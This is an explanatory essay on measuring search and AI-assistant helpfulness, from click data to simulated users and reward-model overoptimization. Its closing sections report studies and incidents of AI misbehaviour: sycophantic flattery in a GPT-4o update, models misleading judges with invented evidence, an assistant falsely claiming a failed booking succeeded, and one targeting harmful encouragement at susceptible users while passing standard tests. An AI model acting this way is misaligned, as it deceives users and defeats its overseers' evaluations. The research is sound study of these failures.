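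Earlier studies of reading time disagreed, perhaps for this reason. In their 2007 review, Joachims and colleagues cite two studies in which people spent longer on news stories that interested them. But when Diane Kelly and Nicholas Belkin studied searching in 2004, reading time didn't indicate whether a document was relevant, and it varied between people and between tasks. In 2005 Steve Fox and others had more success by combining reading time with other signs, such as how the user left the results page. Among people who read for a minute, a combination can separate those who then stopped searching from those who went straight back to the results, but it can't detect that someone stopped because the page had falsely reassured them.

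### Searches without a click

In the cleaned sample of Baidu records that Hager and colleagues analysed, only 47% of sessions included a click. Search companies used to treat a search without a click, called an abandoned query, as a sign of failure. *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search*, a 2009 paper by Li, Huffman and Tokuda, used the term "good abandonment" for cases where the results page itself met the user's need. For example, someone who searches for the weather in Leeds and reads the forecast at the top of the page has no reason to click.

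Li and colleagues studied abandoned queries, those followed by no click, from phones and computers in three locales. The results page might have answered a significant share of them, and that share was higher on phones in all three locales. A company that counted every abandoned query as a failure would therefore have underrated its phone service. It would also have had a reason to remove weather forecasts from the results page, since people would then click to find them.

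Williams, Kiseleva and colleagues (*Detecting Good Abandonment in Mobile Search*, 2016) used how people touched and scrolled the screen to tell good abandonment from bad. Their models were right 75% of the time, significantly better than models using only the query and the rest of the session. That accuracy is useful for comparing averages over many users, but a company that used the models to decide whether one person was satisfied would be wrong one time in four.

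Browsers also fail to report some clicks. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a change at Microsoft that slightly delayed the opening of each result. The delay gave browsers more time to send the record of the click, so people appeared to click more. Apple's Safari sometimes lost over half of these records.

### Mixing two rankings

A company that only wants to know which of two rankings is better can avoid many of these problems by showing both at once. People who compare two lists side by side know that they are taking part in a test, but users of interleaving see a single list and search as usual. The method that Radlinski and Craswell (2010), in *Comparing the Sensitivity of Information Retrieval Metrics*, tested works like picking teams for a friendly game:

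1. A coin toss decides which ranking picks first.
2. That ranking adds its top result to the combined list.
3. The other ranking adds its highest result that isn't already there.
4. The two repeat this, with a new coin toss each round, until the list is full.
5. Whichever ranking contributed more of the results that the user clicks wins that search. A tie doesn't count.

Suppose ranking A starts with the list of side effects, followed by an encyclopedia article, and ranking B starts with the warning about other medicines, followed by a shop. If the coin toss puts A first in the first pair of results and B first in the second, the user sees the list of side effects, the warning, the shop and the article. A click on the warning counts in favour of B. People still favour results near the top of the page, but each ranking is equally likely to go first, so over many searches neither gains from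 this.

Radlinski and Craswell compared interleaving with the usual measures based on relevance judgments, using five pairs of rankings from a commercial search engine. They had about 12,000 judged queries and, for most pairs, 220,000 searches with clicks. Interleaving picked the same winner about 95% of the time with 50,000 searches. The judgment-based measures needed about 5,000 judged queries for similar reliability on the larger changes, and over 10,000 on the smaller ones.

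Interleaving needs so many searches because the differences are tiny. If two rankings are almost equal, the share of n searches that one of them wins typically varies by

0.5 ÷ √n

With 50,000 searches, the typical variation is about 0.22 percentage points. A ranking with a true win rate of 50.4%, the smallest lead among the five pairs, would be ahead about 96% of the time. With 1,000 searches, the typical variation is 1.6 points, and the same ranking would be ahead only 60% of the time. Still, a company with millions of users can easily collect 50,000 searches, while paying people to judge the results of 5,000 queries is expensive.

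Interleaving mostly agreed with the judges. Its results had a correlation of 0.88 with differences in nDCG, though that figure is imprecise because it comes from only five pairs. For one small change, average precision and precision over the first five results were higher for the version the developers expected to be better. nDCG showed no clear difference, and clicks significantly favoured the other version. The comparison can't show whether the judges or the users were right, since the judges didn't know the users' needs and the users chose from short abstracts.

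The clicks also showed how many people a change affected. Between the two most different rankings, nDCG changed on 82% of queries, but only 40% of searches had a click on a result where the rankings differed. Nearly everyone who typed "facebook", for example, clicked the top result, which was the same in both rankings, so improving the results lower down made no difference to them.

A win in interleaving, like a preference between two lists, shows which results attract people but not whether those results help them.

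### The bug that raised revenue

Companies also run experiments in which a random group of users gets a new version of the site while the rest keep the old one. In one such experiment on Bing, Microsoft's search engine, a bug gave some users very poor results. Kohavi and colleagues report that, among these users, queries per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%. Bing's executives wanted to increase both measures in the long run. People who didn't find what they wanted searched again, and the advertisements looked better beside the poor results.

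Kohavi and colleagues explained the first increase by splitting queries per user into two parts:

queries per user = sessions per user × queries per session

A session starts with a query and ends when the user has been inactive for 30 minutes. Suppose a typical user starts ten sessions a month and makes two queries in each. The other rows show what might happen when results get worse or better.

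| Version | Sessions per user | Queries per session | Queries per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal results | 10 | 2.0 | 20.0 |
| Poor results, at first | 10 | 2.2 | 22.0 |
| Poor results, once people start to go elsewhere | 8 | 2.5 | 20.0 |
| Better results | 11 | 1.8 | 19.8 |

The version with better results ranks worst of the four on queries per user. Its users come back more often and need fewer queries each time, as they should with a good search engine. A company that wants to serve its users should therefore try to raise sessions per user and lower queries per session.

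Queries per session can also fall because people give up, so Kohavi and colleagues wanted it to fall only if users still completed their tasks, which Bing couldn't easily detect. They therefore chose sessions per user as the key measure for experiments, reasoning that satisfied people come back more. A company can't raise sessions per user simply by making each search take longer, as it can with queries per user.

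Sessions per user changes slowly, though. Most people search when something comes up in their lives, and a slightly better ranking won't give them more to search for. In *Seven Rules of Thumb for Web Site Experimenters*, Kohavi gives 0.25% as the standard deviation of the effects across thousands of Bing experiments. A 2% improvement would be eight standard deviations from zero, which would be a reason to look for a mistake.

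Such small effects require enormous experiments. If the standard deviation of sessions per user equals the average, a company needs about 2.5 million users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.25% change. Running the experiment for longer doesn't help much either. The uncertainty in the percentage change is roughly proportional to

(standard deviation ÷ average) ÷ √(number of users)

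Collecting data for more weeks does little to reduce the uncertainty. More people join, but the gap between frequent and occasional users also widens, so the standard deviation grows faster than the average, which cancels most of the gain from the extra users. Over 31 days of Bing data, the uncertainty relative to the average changed by less than 10%. To reduce it, the company has to include more users each day.

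People do remember bad results. In another Microsoft experiment, a bug gave users a very bad experience, and their behaviour had not fully recovered three months after the experiment ended. A one-week experiment that counted queries would have missed most of the damage.

Even so, sessions per user is a proxy. If our searcher reads the list of side effects, leaves unsure and searches again an hour later, that counts as two sessions and looks like loyalty. Someone who takes the dose after reading bad advice and comes to no harm will use the same search engine again. The measure works best when people eventually find out that a search has failed them, but the lawyers who used STAIRS never found out.

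### When an AI answer sits above the results

Short answers on the results page had already changed what a missing click meant. Khabsa, Crook and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Account for Good Abandonment in Search Success Metrics*, describe how search companies first took abandonment as a sign of dissatisfaction, then had to reconsider as they began to answer questions directly. Those answers covered topics such as weather, flights and currency, where the need is usually obvious from the query. A language model's answer can appear above the results for almost any question, including ones where the user has left most of the need out of the query.

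Ma (2026), in *Bayesian Rational Search Engine User*, gives a way to think about the effect. In Ma's mathematical model, the user pays a fixed cost in time and attention to inspect each result. At every step they compare that cost with what they expect to gain over the best thing they already have, which may be a result they have read or a fallback from elsewhere. They may stop after one result for any of three reasons:

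- They trusted the ranking and never planned to look further.
- The result was so good that more searching wasn't worth the effort.
- The result was so bad that they gave up on the whole page.

The records look the same in all three cases. But a mediocre result may keep people looking. Ma concludes that how far someone reads is not a simple measure of their satisfaction or the page's quality.

Ma's model covers a single ranked list and leaves out panels above it, but an AI answer fits naturally into the model as a better fallback. Suppose a result has a 50% chance of being worth 10 points to the user and is otherwise worthless, and opening it takes 2 points of effort. With no fallback, the expected gain is 0.5 × 10 = 5, which is more than the effort, so the user opens it. If the user has just read an AI answer that seems worth 7 points, the result can improve on it by only 3. The expected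 gain is then 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, which is less than the effort, so the user doesn't click.

The calculation uses what the answer seems to be worth. An answer that lists the side effects of ibuprofen could seem worth 7 to our searcher whether or not it mentions the interaction with blood pressure tablets. Either way, it would remove the click on the NHS warning. If clicks on the warning fell from 40 in 1,000 searches to 10, a company couldn't tell whether the AI answer had passed on the warning or had stopped people from looking for it.

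The remaining clicks are also harder to interpret. They come disproportionately from people who doubted the answer, wanted more detail or never read it, so they are a poor guide to what everyone else needed. The correction for position would also need new estimates, because a long answer pushes the results down the screen, so fewer people will see the first result.

Better answers may worsen the shortage of evidence. Ma shows that people stop sooner when a ranking is more informative, so the company collects less feedback on lower results, including any that deserve to move up. A convincing answer would have the same effect on every result below it. Where people stop is still informative, though. Ma trained a ranking on how far Baidu's users had read, and it agreed with expert judgements better than rankings trained on clicks did.

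A company could hide the AI answer from a random group of users and compare what they do with what other users do. This would show how many clicks the answer replaces and whether people who saw it search again less often, but not whether they were right to stop searching. Ma points out that a purchase or a completed booking can help separate people who found what they wanted from those who gave up. A hotel site already records such events, but the search engine has no record of whether our searcher took the tablet.

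## Tests of whether AI assistants grasp what a user wants

A conversation with an assistant may contain more information about what the user needs than a search engine's records do, because the user can explain it in their own words. But a tester still has to decide what the assistant should have understood from those words. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, have published long documents about what their models should infer from a request.

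### How developers define helpfulness

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values that Anthropic tries to train into Claude. It lists five things Claude should attend to in order to be helpful, and rejects defining helpfulness as naive instruction-following or as pleasing the user. The last column applies the five things to our searcher, who has typed "ibuprofen side effects" to an assistant.

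| What Claude should attend to | Meaning | For our searcher |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate desires | What the person is asking for, read neither too literally nor too liberally | A list of side effects |
| Final goals | The motive behind the request | Deciding whether to take a dose tonight |
| Background desiderata | Standards an answer should meet, even if the person would never mention them | Plain words, and not many of them |
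| Autonomy | The person's right to decide about their own life | The choice is theirs, even if it's unwise |
| Wellbeing | The person's long-term flourishing | Healthy kidneys next year |

Immediate desires go a little beyond topical relevance. Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several words, and matching by subject would not show this. Final goals are close to Patrick Wilson's situational relevance, and background desiderata resemble the criteria people gave in interviews, such as clarity and depth. Wellbeing is a broader version of Soergel's utility, since it extends beyond the current task. Autonomy has no counterpart among the kinds of relevance, probably because a search engine that returns a list already leaves the decision to the user.

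The constitution has no weights for these five things. Claude should find the most plausible interpretation of what people want and balance the considerations appropriately. Askell and colleagues deliberately chose judgment over strict rules, and acknowledge that this makes behaviour harder to predict and evaluate. If our searcher mentions the tablets but asks for the maximum dose and no lecture, one tester could cite the constitution to mark down an answer that includes a warning, for ignoring autonomy, and another could cite it to mark down an answer without one, for ignoring wellbeing.

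OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a new version built around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection explains how past conversations, memories and other context should inform the model's inferences about what a person wants. The model also shouldn't adopt a point of view just because the user seems to want to hear it.

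Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage about two opposite mistakes. One is to follow instructions only literally or aim for immediate approval. The other is to decide privately what someone "really" wants. To avoid both, the model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences, or a chance to think again. If someone might regret sending an angry email, the model can raise this, but it mustn't treat its prediction of what they will decide as a decision they have already made.

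This standard is more demanding than satisfaction, but the user still makes the final judgment. By this standard, the lawyers who used STAIRS were badly served, because they would have wanted the missing documents if they had known about them. It is also hard to test, since nobody can observe what a user would have thought of something they didn't see. The Spec leaves the weighting open too, because the model should raise these considerations "when appropriate". Mowshowitz complains that several principles already settle many of the new examples, so the examples don't help with difficult cases. A tester who used them as test questions would probably learn little from a high score.

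An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, from October 2025, included instructions on when to ask the user questions. If the user's intent was unclear, the model was to give a robust answer or a safe guess where it could, state its assumptions and ask questions as appropriate. It was to assume that users want roughly what an "average, reasonable human being" wants, avoid trivial questions, and be more cautious before doing anything hard to undo. In one example, the assistant confirms a $4,000 budget before booking a business trip. Mowshowitz considers the 2026 version similar in philosophy and practice to the one it replaced, with a longer discussion of when to check with the user.

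Assuming that the user is average works well for a request for a stroganoff recipe. But the average person who types "ibuprofen side effects" may well take no blood pressure tablets, so under that assumption a plain list is the best answer. A more robust answer would add a sentence about other medicines to the list, which would take a nursing student a few extra seconds to read.

Both companies describe these documents as aims. Anthropic warns that Claude won't always live up to the constitution, and *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports a similar admission from OpenAI. Finding out how well models infer what people want therefore requires testing them.

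### Questions with missing details

A simple way to test inference is to ask the same question twice, once as a person put it and once with the missing details filled in. If the model does much better on the second version, it failed to infer those details from the first.

Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, applied this idea to widely used sets of test questions. The question in their title could refer to several sports, countries and seasons. A language model they used to classify the questions labelled 16% to more than half of them as underspecified, depending on the set. Models scored significantly lower on those questions. Since vague questions might also be difficult in other ways, Huang and colleagues rewrote them to include the missing details without changing the official answers, and scores consistently improved.

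This test treats the official answer as what the user wanted. If a model names the richest club in one country's championship and the answer key lists a club from another country, the model gets no credit, even though some people asking the question would have wanted its answer. Huang and colleagues conclude that many apparent failures come from the questions rather than the limits of the models. They also treat the gain from rewriting the questions as an upper bound, since an assistant in a real conversation has no answer key from which to work out which details to add.

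In *What Users Leave Unsaid*, Choi, Son and colleagues (2026) collected 653 questions that people had asked about images in Korean online communities and paired each with an explicit rewrite. They tested 45 models that can read both text and images. Even GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, leading models of 2025 that have since been replaced, scored under 50% on the original questions. The rewrites raised scores by 8 to 22 points, and smaller models gained the most.

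Searching the web didn't make up for the missing details. Models that searched with the original question did worse than models that got the explicit question and couldn't search. This is what one would expect if the missing details are about the person asking, since a search can find pages about ramipril but not the fact that our searcher takes it.

The 653 questions were filtered from about 86,000 candidates (0.76%), so the scores don't show how models do on a typical question. Whoever wrote each rewrite also had to decide what the asker meant. Both tests therefore share the assumption behind test collections that one reading of a request can stand for everyone's. They also share the assumption of completeness, because a good answer to a reading that nobody wrote down earns no credit.

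### Whether the model asks

An assistant that can't infer a missing detail can ask for it. The 2026 paper *Knowing but Not Showing* reports in its full title that language models recognize ambiguity but rarely ask clarifying questions. A test that only asks a model whether a request is ambiguous would therefore overestimate how well it handles such requests from users.

Testers have to decide what counts as asking. *AM-Bench* (2026), a test of agents (models that carry out tasks in several steps), counts any explicit request to the user for information, scope, constraints, approval or permission that the task needs. It doesn't count private reasoning about the ambiguity, rhetorical questions or optional offers at the end. A question counts even if the agent carries on without waiting for a reply.

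Nobody replies in this test, so the researchers estimate what would have happened. They run the same agent three times on a complete version of the task and average the results. An agent that asks a question on the incomplete version gets that average in place of its own result:

estimated result = (1 − C) × Y + C × F

Here C is 1 if the agent asked and 0 if it didn't, Y is the result it got, and F is the average for the complete version.

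The formula treats every qualifying question as if it had obtained all the missing information. Suppose agents succeed on 80% of complete tasks, and on 30% of incomplete ones when they don't ask. If they ask in 40 runs out of 100, the estimated success rate is 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 80% = 50%. But if half of those questions only requested permission to start, their answers would add no missing information. Those 20 runs would presumably succeed 30% of the time, and the true rate would be 40%. *AM-Bench* acknowledges that its estimates don't measure runs that continue after an answer.

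*When and What to Ask* (2026) deals with this by using ordinary questions whose answers are already known. Its test, AskBench, turns them into conversations in which the user reveals missing information only when the model asks for it. Each conversation has a checklist, so a tester can see which missing item the model failed to obtain. In a version about our searcher, the items might be the tablets and the decision about tonight. A second part of the test covers users who are confidently wrong, such as someone who insists that a water tablet has nothing to do with blood pressure. When the researchers used the checklists to reward a model in training, both its answers and its questions improved.

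A model gets no credit for a good question that the checklist's writer didn't think of. A pharmacist might ask whether our searcher has ever had a stomach ulcer, but asking the same question wouldn't raise a model's score if ulcers weren't on the list. TREC has the same problem with a relevant document that no system in its pool retrieved.

Questions also take up the user's time. *Asking What Matters* (2026) tested this on software tasks, where a model could question a simulated user before starting work. Performance often levelled off or fell as models asked more, because the extra answers filled the model's input with irrelevant or unusable information. The researchers trained a model called CLARITI to ask questions that mattered to the task and that the user could probably answer. It matched GPT-5's score of about 37% while asking an average of 3.0 questions, compared with GPT-5's 5.1.

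Whether the user can answer matters as much as whether the missing fact is important. A question costs everyone who gets it a little effort, c, but helps only those for whom the missing fact changes the answer. If a share p of users are in that position, a share q of them can answer, and the answer is worth g to them, then asking is worthwhile when

p × q × g > c

Suppose 20% of the people who ask about ibuprofen take blood pressure tablets, nearly all of those who do know it, and the warning is worth 50 times the effort of answering a question. Then asking "do you take any other medicines?" is easily worthwhile. Asking what type of diuretic they take may not be worthwhile, since many people would have to find the packet. A good assistant could ask the first question, then explain where to find the tablet's name only to people who answered yes.

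A test that contains only incomplete requests can't detect unnecessary questions. The best strategy in such a test is to ask every time, which would annoy users in daily use. Testers could instead score questions the way search researchers score retrieved documents, by recall and precision. If 30 of 100 requests need a question, a model that always asks has a recall of 100% and a precision of 30%. A model that asks 25 questions, 20 of them needed, has a recall of 67% and a precision of 80%.

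In all these tests, the user's need is also fixed before the conversation starts, and the model only has to extract the missing facts. But the librarians Taylor interviewed said that their clients often worked out what they wanted while answering questions, so a good question changed the request as well as completing it.

### Needs that emerge over several turns

People often add details later without being asked. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban, Hayashi and colleagues split complete instructions from existing tests into pieces, which a simulated user revealed over several turns. Across six kinds of task, models did 39% worse on average than when they got everything in one message. They tended to fill gaps with assumptions, attempt a full answer too soon and then stick to it.

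The details come out whether or not the model asks, so this test measures how well a model revises its first guess. Our searcher, for example, might mention the tablets only after reading the list of side effects. An assistant that had already called ibuprofen safe for most people would then have to withdraw that reassurance clearly. Laban and colleagues tested models from early 2025 or earlier, so the loss may be a different size in models from late 2026.

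UserBench, which Qian and colleagues published in 2025, also requires the model to draw out what the user wants. In its travel-planning tasks, a simulated user starts with a vague goal and reveals preferences gradually, often indirectly. On average, models' answers met all the preferences only 20% of the time, and even the best models uncovered fewer than 30% of the preferences by actively seeking them.

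These tests drop one assumption behind test collections, that each item can be judged separately, because the value of a reply depends on what came before it. But they still assume that needs are stable, since the tester fixes the user's intent at the start and the user's messages gradually reveal it. A real traveller who hears the price of a direct flight might decide that changing planes isn't so bad, and an assistant that kept to the original preference would then be wrong.

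### Who the simulated user is

A simulated user is usually a language model instructed to play a person with a particular goal. The tester chooses the goal, and the assistant tries to discover it. Using simulated users makes tests of conversation cheap and repeatable, which is also why test collections replaced searchers with judges.

This hidden intent comes from a question with a known answer in AskBench, from an instruction written for an earlier test in the test by Laban and colleagues, and from a set of travel preferences in UserBench. In each case the tester can check the assistant's work against a fixed specification. Several trips or computer programs may be acceptable, but only one account of what the user wants is correct.

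In Taylor's terms, the simulated user starts with a formalized need, a clear statement of the question, and passes on a shortened version. The assistant only has to recover the original statement. The test leaves out the vague dissatisfaction a person feels before they can put it into words. A simulated version of our searcher would have "takes a diuretic for high blood pressure" in its instructions, so it would correctly answer a question about blood pressure medicines, whereas the real person, who thinks of the diuretic as a water tablet, might say no.

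Several studies have compared simulated users with real ones. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that the two groups' conversations with agents had similar numbers of turns and words, but simulated users asked questions and used polite phrases about twice as often. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared real and simulated users talking to the same models about the same broad subjects. It scored users from 1 to 10 on how readily they agreed with the assistant and praised its replies, and 90% of real users scored 1. In *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026), where users worked with a model in interactive virtual worlds, simulated users' messages were about as long as real users' but much more frequent, and often announced what the user was about to do next.

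| Source | Measure | People | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Lost in Simulation* | Turns that include a question | 9.8% | 18.8% |
| *Lost in Simulation* | Turns with a polite phrase | 19.9% | 39.2% |
| *PRISM-X* | Average score for agreeing with the assistant | 1.18 | 3.41 |
| *Interactive Visual Gym* | Words per utterance | 5.87 | 7.38 |

The last study classified only 154 human utterances, against 63,512 simulated ones, so it gives only a rough picture of how people talk. But the differences between real and simulated users are mostly consistent. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) found that simulated users write longer, more readable messages, make fewer grammatical mistakes and are more easily satisfied. Real users most often wanted to find information or have something written, while simulated users often asked for analysis or guidance on methods. A chatbot's score with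 simulated users may therefore be too high, and may partly reflect skills that real users need less.

Simulated users also resemble one another too closely. *PRISM-X* measured how much different users' messages varied within the same subject, and found much less variety among simulated users than real ones. The two groups' distributions differed by over 0.90 on a statistic that reaches 1 when they don't overlap at all. A thousand simulated conversations may therefore provide much less information than a thousand real ones, just as a panel of similar model judges provides less than a varied one. Users with unusual needs, such as our searcher, are the most likely to be missing.

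In experiments with human judges, rankings survived large disagreements. These errors could still distort comparisons between assistants, because a talkative user helps some assistants more than others. Suppose real users volunteer an important fact in 20% of conversations, and simulated users do so in 60%. One assistant never asks for the fact and another always does, and each succeeds if it learns the fact and fails otherwise. With real users, the first succeeds 20% of the time and the second 100%. With simulated users, the gap shrinks from 80 points to 40. If the second assistant were worse at the rest of the task, asking for the fact might no longer be enough to put it ahead.

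Testers can check whether a simulator is good enough, much as Cooper proposed checking simple measures against users' own valuations. *SimulatorArena* (2025) does this in two ways. First, a language model rates how similar real and simulated messages are in style, and tries to identify which of two conversations involved a real person. If the simulator were perfect, the model could only guess, and would be right half the time. Second, the paper compares people's ratings of assistants they had talked to with automatic ratings of the same assistants talking to simulators.

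The second check is much more useful for choosing between assistants. A simulator could rank assistants correctly even if it writes nothing like a person, and perfectly reproducing people's typing mistakes wouldn't prevent it from revealing the wrong information at the wrong time.

Simulated users can be made more realistic. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* found that UserLM, a model trained on messages from real users, generally behaved more like them. *Lost in Simulation* reduced some of the gaps between simulated and real users by telling the simulated ones to be less polite. Training on real messages can reproduce how people write and when they complain, but those messages leave out whatever users never told the assistant.

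### Estimating satisfaction from the conversation

Developers can avoid simulation by studying conversations with real users, who bring their own needs. Few users rate a conversation, so researchers have tried to estimate satisfaction from what users said and did.

These tests began with the voice assistants of the 2010s. In *Understanding User Satisfaction with Intelligent Assistants* (2016), Kiseleva, Williams and colleagues had people use a voice assistant to control a device, search the web and carry out multi-step searches, then asked how satisfied they were. Whether the assistant completed the task mattered most for something like making a phone call, but the effort it took mattered more for planning a night out. Developers who estimated satisfaction from task completion alone would therefore have been misled about the night out. Satisfaction with the whole task also couldn't be reduced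 to satisfaction with each request.

Language models made it possible to use the content of the conversation. In 2024, Lin and colleagues at Microsoft described a method for doing this, called SPUR. A model reads conversations that people have labelled as satisfying or not, picks out the reasons for the labels, and condenses them into a rubric, which it then uses to score new conversations. This was more accurate than methods that turn the text into numbers and train a classifier on them. A developer can also read the rubric to see why a conversation scored badly.

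The rubric can only use what people express, which is less than one might expect. In *Lost in Simulation*, four-fifths of real users' turns contained no "please", "thank you", apology or similar phrase, so missing thanks are weak evidence of a bad answer. People also differ in how they express themselves. Participants in Nigeria asked questions in 4.3% of their turns, less than half the rate for all participants. An estimator that treated follow-up questions as a sign that the first answer had failed would tend to overestimate the Nigerian users' satisfaction. It would repeat the assumption of consistency by interpreting the evidence the same way for everyone.

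Satisfaction estimates also rely on the assumption of completeness, that users have seen everything that could change their opinion. A perfect estimator would correctly rate our searcher as happy with the list of side effects. But according to OpenAI's Model Spec, immediate approval is the wrong goal, so it still would not measure what OpenAI says it is aiming for.

Studies with real participants can collect better evidence, though many still measure only the user's opinion. In 2025, Wu and colleagues trained a model, CollabLLM, by rewarding replies based on their effect on the rest of a simulated conversation. They then had 201 people write documents with an assistant. CollabLLM's users were 17.6% more satisfied and spent 10.4% less time. The time saved doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but a person can finish a document quickly and be happy with it without noticing a serious mistake.

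It helps if users write down their goal before they see any answer, because a tester can then compare the result with that goal, and a persuasive answer can't change the standard afterwards. But our searcher might write only "find out if ibuprofen has bad side effects" and report that evening that the assistant had fully met the goal.

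## What happens when assistants are trained on user approval

Developers use reports like our searcher's contented one to train assistants as well as to compare them. One mistaken rating does little harm when it is averaged with thousands of others to compare two assistants, but errors in the ratings used for training can change the answers people get. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people say which of two answers they prefer, and a program called a reward model learns to predict their choices. The developer then adjusts the assistant to give answers the reward model scores highly more often. Some developers also reward the assistant directly when a user gives an answer a thumbs-up.

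### Picking the best of a hundred answers

Suppose an answer's score is its true value to the user plus an unrelated error, and both follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If a developer averages the scores of 1,000 answers from one assistant, the errors mostly cancel out, as judges' disagreements do over many topics. The average is typically off by only about 0.03, so the score is good enough to compare two assistants.

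Now suppose the developer uses the same score to pick the best of 100 answers to one question. The scores have a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41, and the highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean:

expected score of the winner ≈ 2.51 × 1.41 ≈ 3.5

True value and error contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so on average each makes up half of the winning answer's score, or about 1.8. If the developer could see the true values, they could pick the best answer, which would be worth about 2.5.

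Picking still helps, because 1.8 is a lot better than the 0 of an average answer. In this model, picking from more answers helps further. The best of 10,000 scores about 5.4 and is worth about 2.7. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule, which for averages of 0 is

expected true value = score × variance of true value ÷ (variance of true value + variance of error)

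By this rule, a higher score always means a higher expected value, however large the errors are.

Training on a reward model's scores can do more harm than using them to pick answers, because training changes what the assistant writes. Suppose the reward model gives half a point too much to any answer that sounds certain. A developer who uses the scores to pick from 100 answers will choose a certain-sounding one a little too often. A developer who trains on the scores makes the assistant sound certain more often, so the next batch contains more such answers to reward, and eventually nearly every answer gets the extra half point. If the assistant sounds certain because it leaves out the warning about blood pressure tablets, its score rises as its answers get worse. Averaging over 1,000 answers no longer removes the error, because nearly all of them have the same one.

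### When more training lowers the true score

Gao and colleagues measured the effect of optimizing an assistant for predicted approval. Having people judge the answers at every stage would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large reward model instead. They had it label pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on those labels. Then they optimized an assistant for the smaller models' scores. As optimization continued, the large model's score, which they treated as the true one, rose at first and then fell.

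For picking the best of n answers, the true score followed

true score = d × (α − β × d), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1) ÷ n)

Here d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from what the assistant would normally write, and α and β depend on the reward model. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the true score would peak at 1 with the best of about 150 answers. It would fall to 0.66 with the best of 60,000 and back to 0 with the best of about 24 million. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning gave a differently shaped curve that also rose and then fell. Independent errors like those in the first example can't produce a fall, so something else must have been wrong with the smaller models' scores.

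These were models from the GPT-3 generation, and the "true" score came from another model. But the pattern has since appeared with other methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train on people's preferences without a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the best point to stop optimizing must depend on how many comparisons the developer has collected.

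### The flattering update to ChatGPT

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call such behaviour sycophancy, a term that covers flattery and unwarranted agreement.

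The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, such as better use of memory and fresher data, had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Each of the other changes had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI called this explanation an early assessment and did not estimate how much of the flattery came from the ratings alone.

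The update had also passed its tests. OpenAI gave it to a small group of users and compared their ratings and usage with those of other users, and the group seemed to like it. None of the tests required before release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well, and later called that the wrong decision.

So users' ratings helped both to train the model and to judge whether the training had worked. An assistant that has learned to earn a thumbs-up will do well on that check whether or not it has become more helpful. The bug at Bing also improved the company's numbers while making the product worse. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

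### Controlled experiments on training

An experimenter can train a model on approval and check separately whether its answers are right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) did this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using programming problems and questions about long passages. They hired 35 people, who had three minutes to judge each answer about a passage, and ten students, who had ten minutes to judge each program. After the model was trained, the judges approved more of its answers, but hardly any more of the answers were correct.

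| Task | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for the task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers, using invented evidence that the judges found convincing. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the judges wrote.

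A later check of the code cast doubt on these results. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the reward models for the questions were never given the passage. The model in training was given only the beginning of it, which in about 87% of cases didn't contain enough information to settle the question. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to give answers that sounded correct.

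Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three settings with full passages and a newer model, which they let reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text mattered. In the original setup, though, accuracy had fallen as the reward rose. It didn't fall this time, so the newer model or the reasoning may explain part of the difference. They didn't repeat the study with human judges.

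Wen's team said that limited information is realistic in human evaluation. A company training an assistant would hardly cut the passages short on purpose, so the 2024 figures are poor evidence about RLHF with well-informed raters. But like that reward model, many users have too little information to check an answer. Our searcher can see whether an answer about ibuprofen is clear and confident, but can't compare it with what pharmacologists know.

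Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Users tended to give a thumbs-down when the assistant mentioned the error, so it learned to say the booking had gone through. In another setting, users wanted encouragement for things like drug use or violence, and the assistant learned to give it.

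The assistant also learned to direct harmful encouragement at the users who rewarded it. When only 2% of the simulated users did so, it identified them from descriptions of their character and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity were then no different from before training. An average over all users would also hide the problem, because 98% of them would have no complaint.

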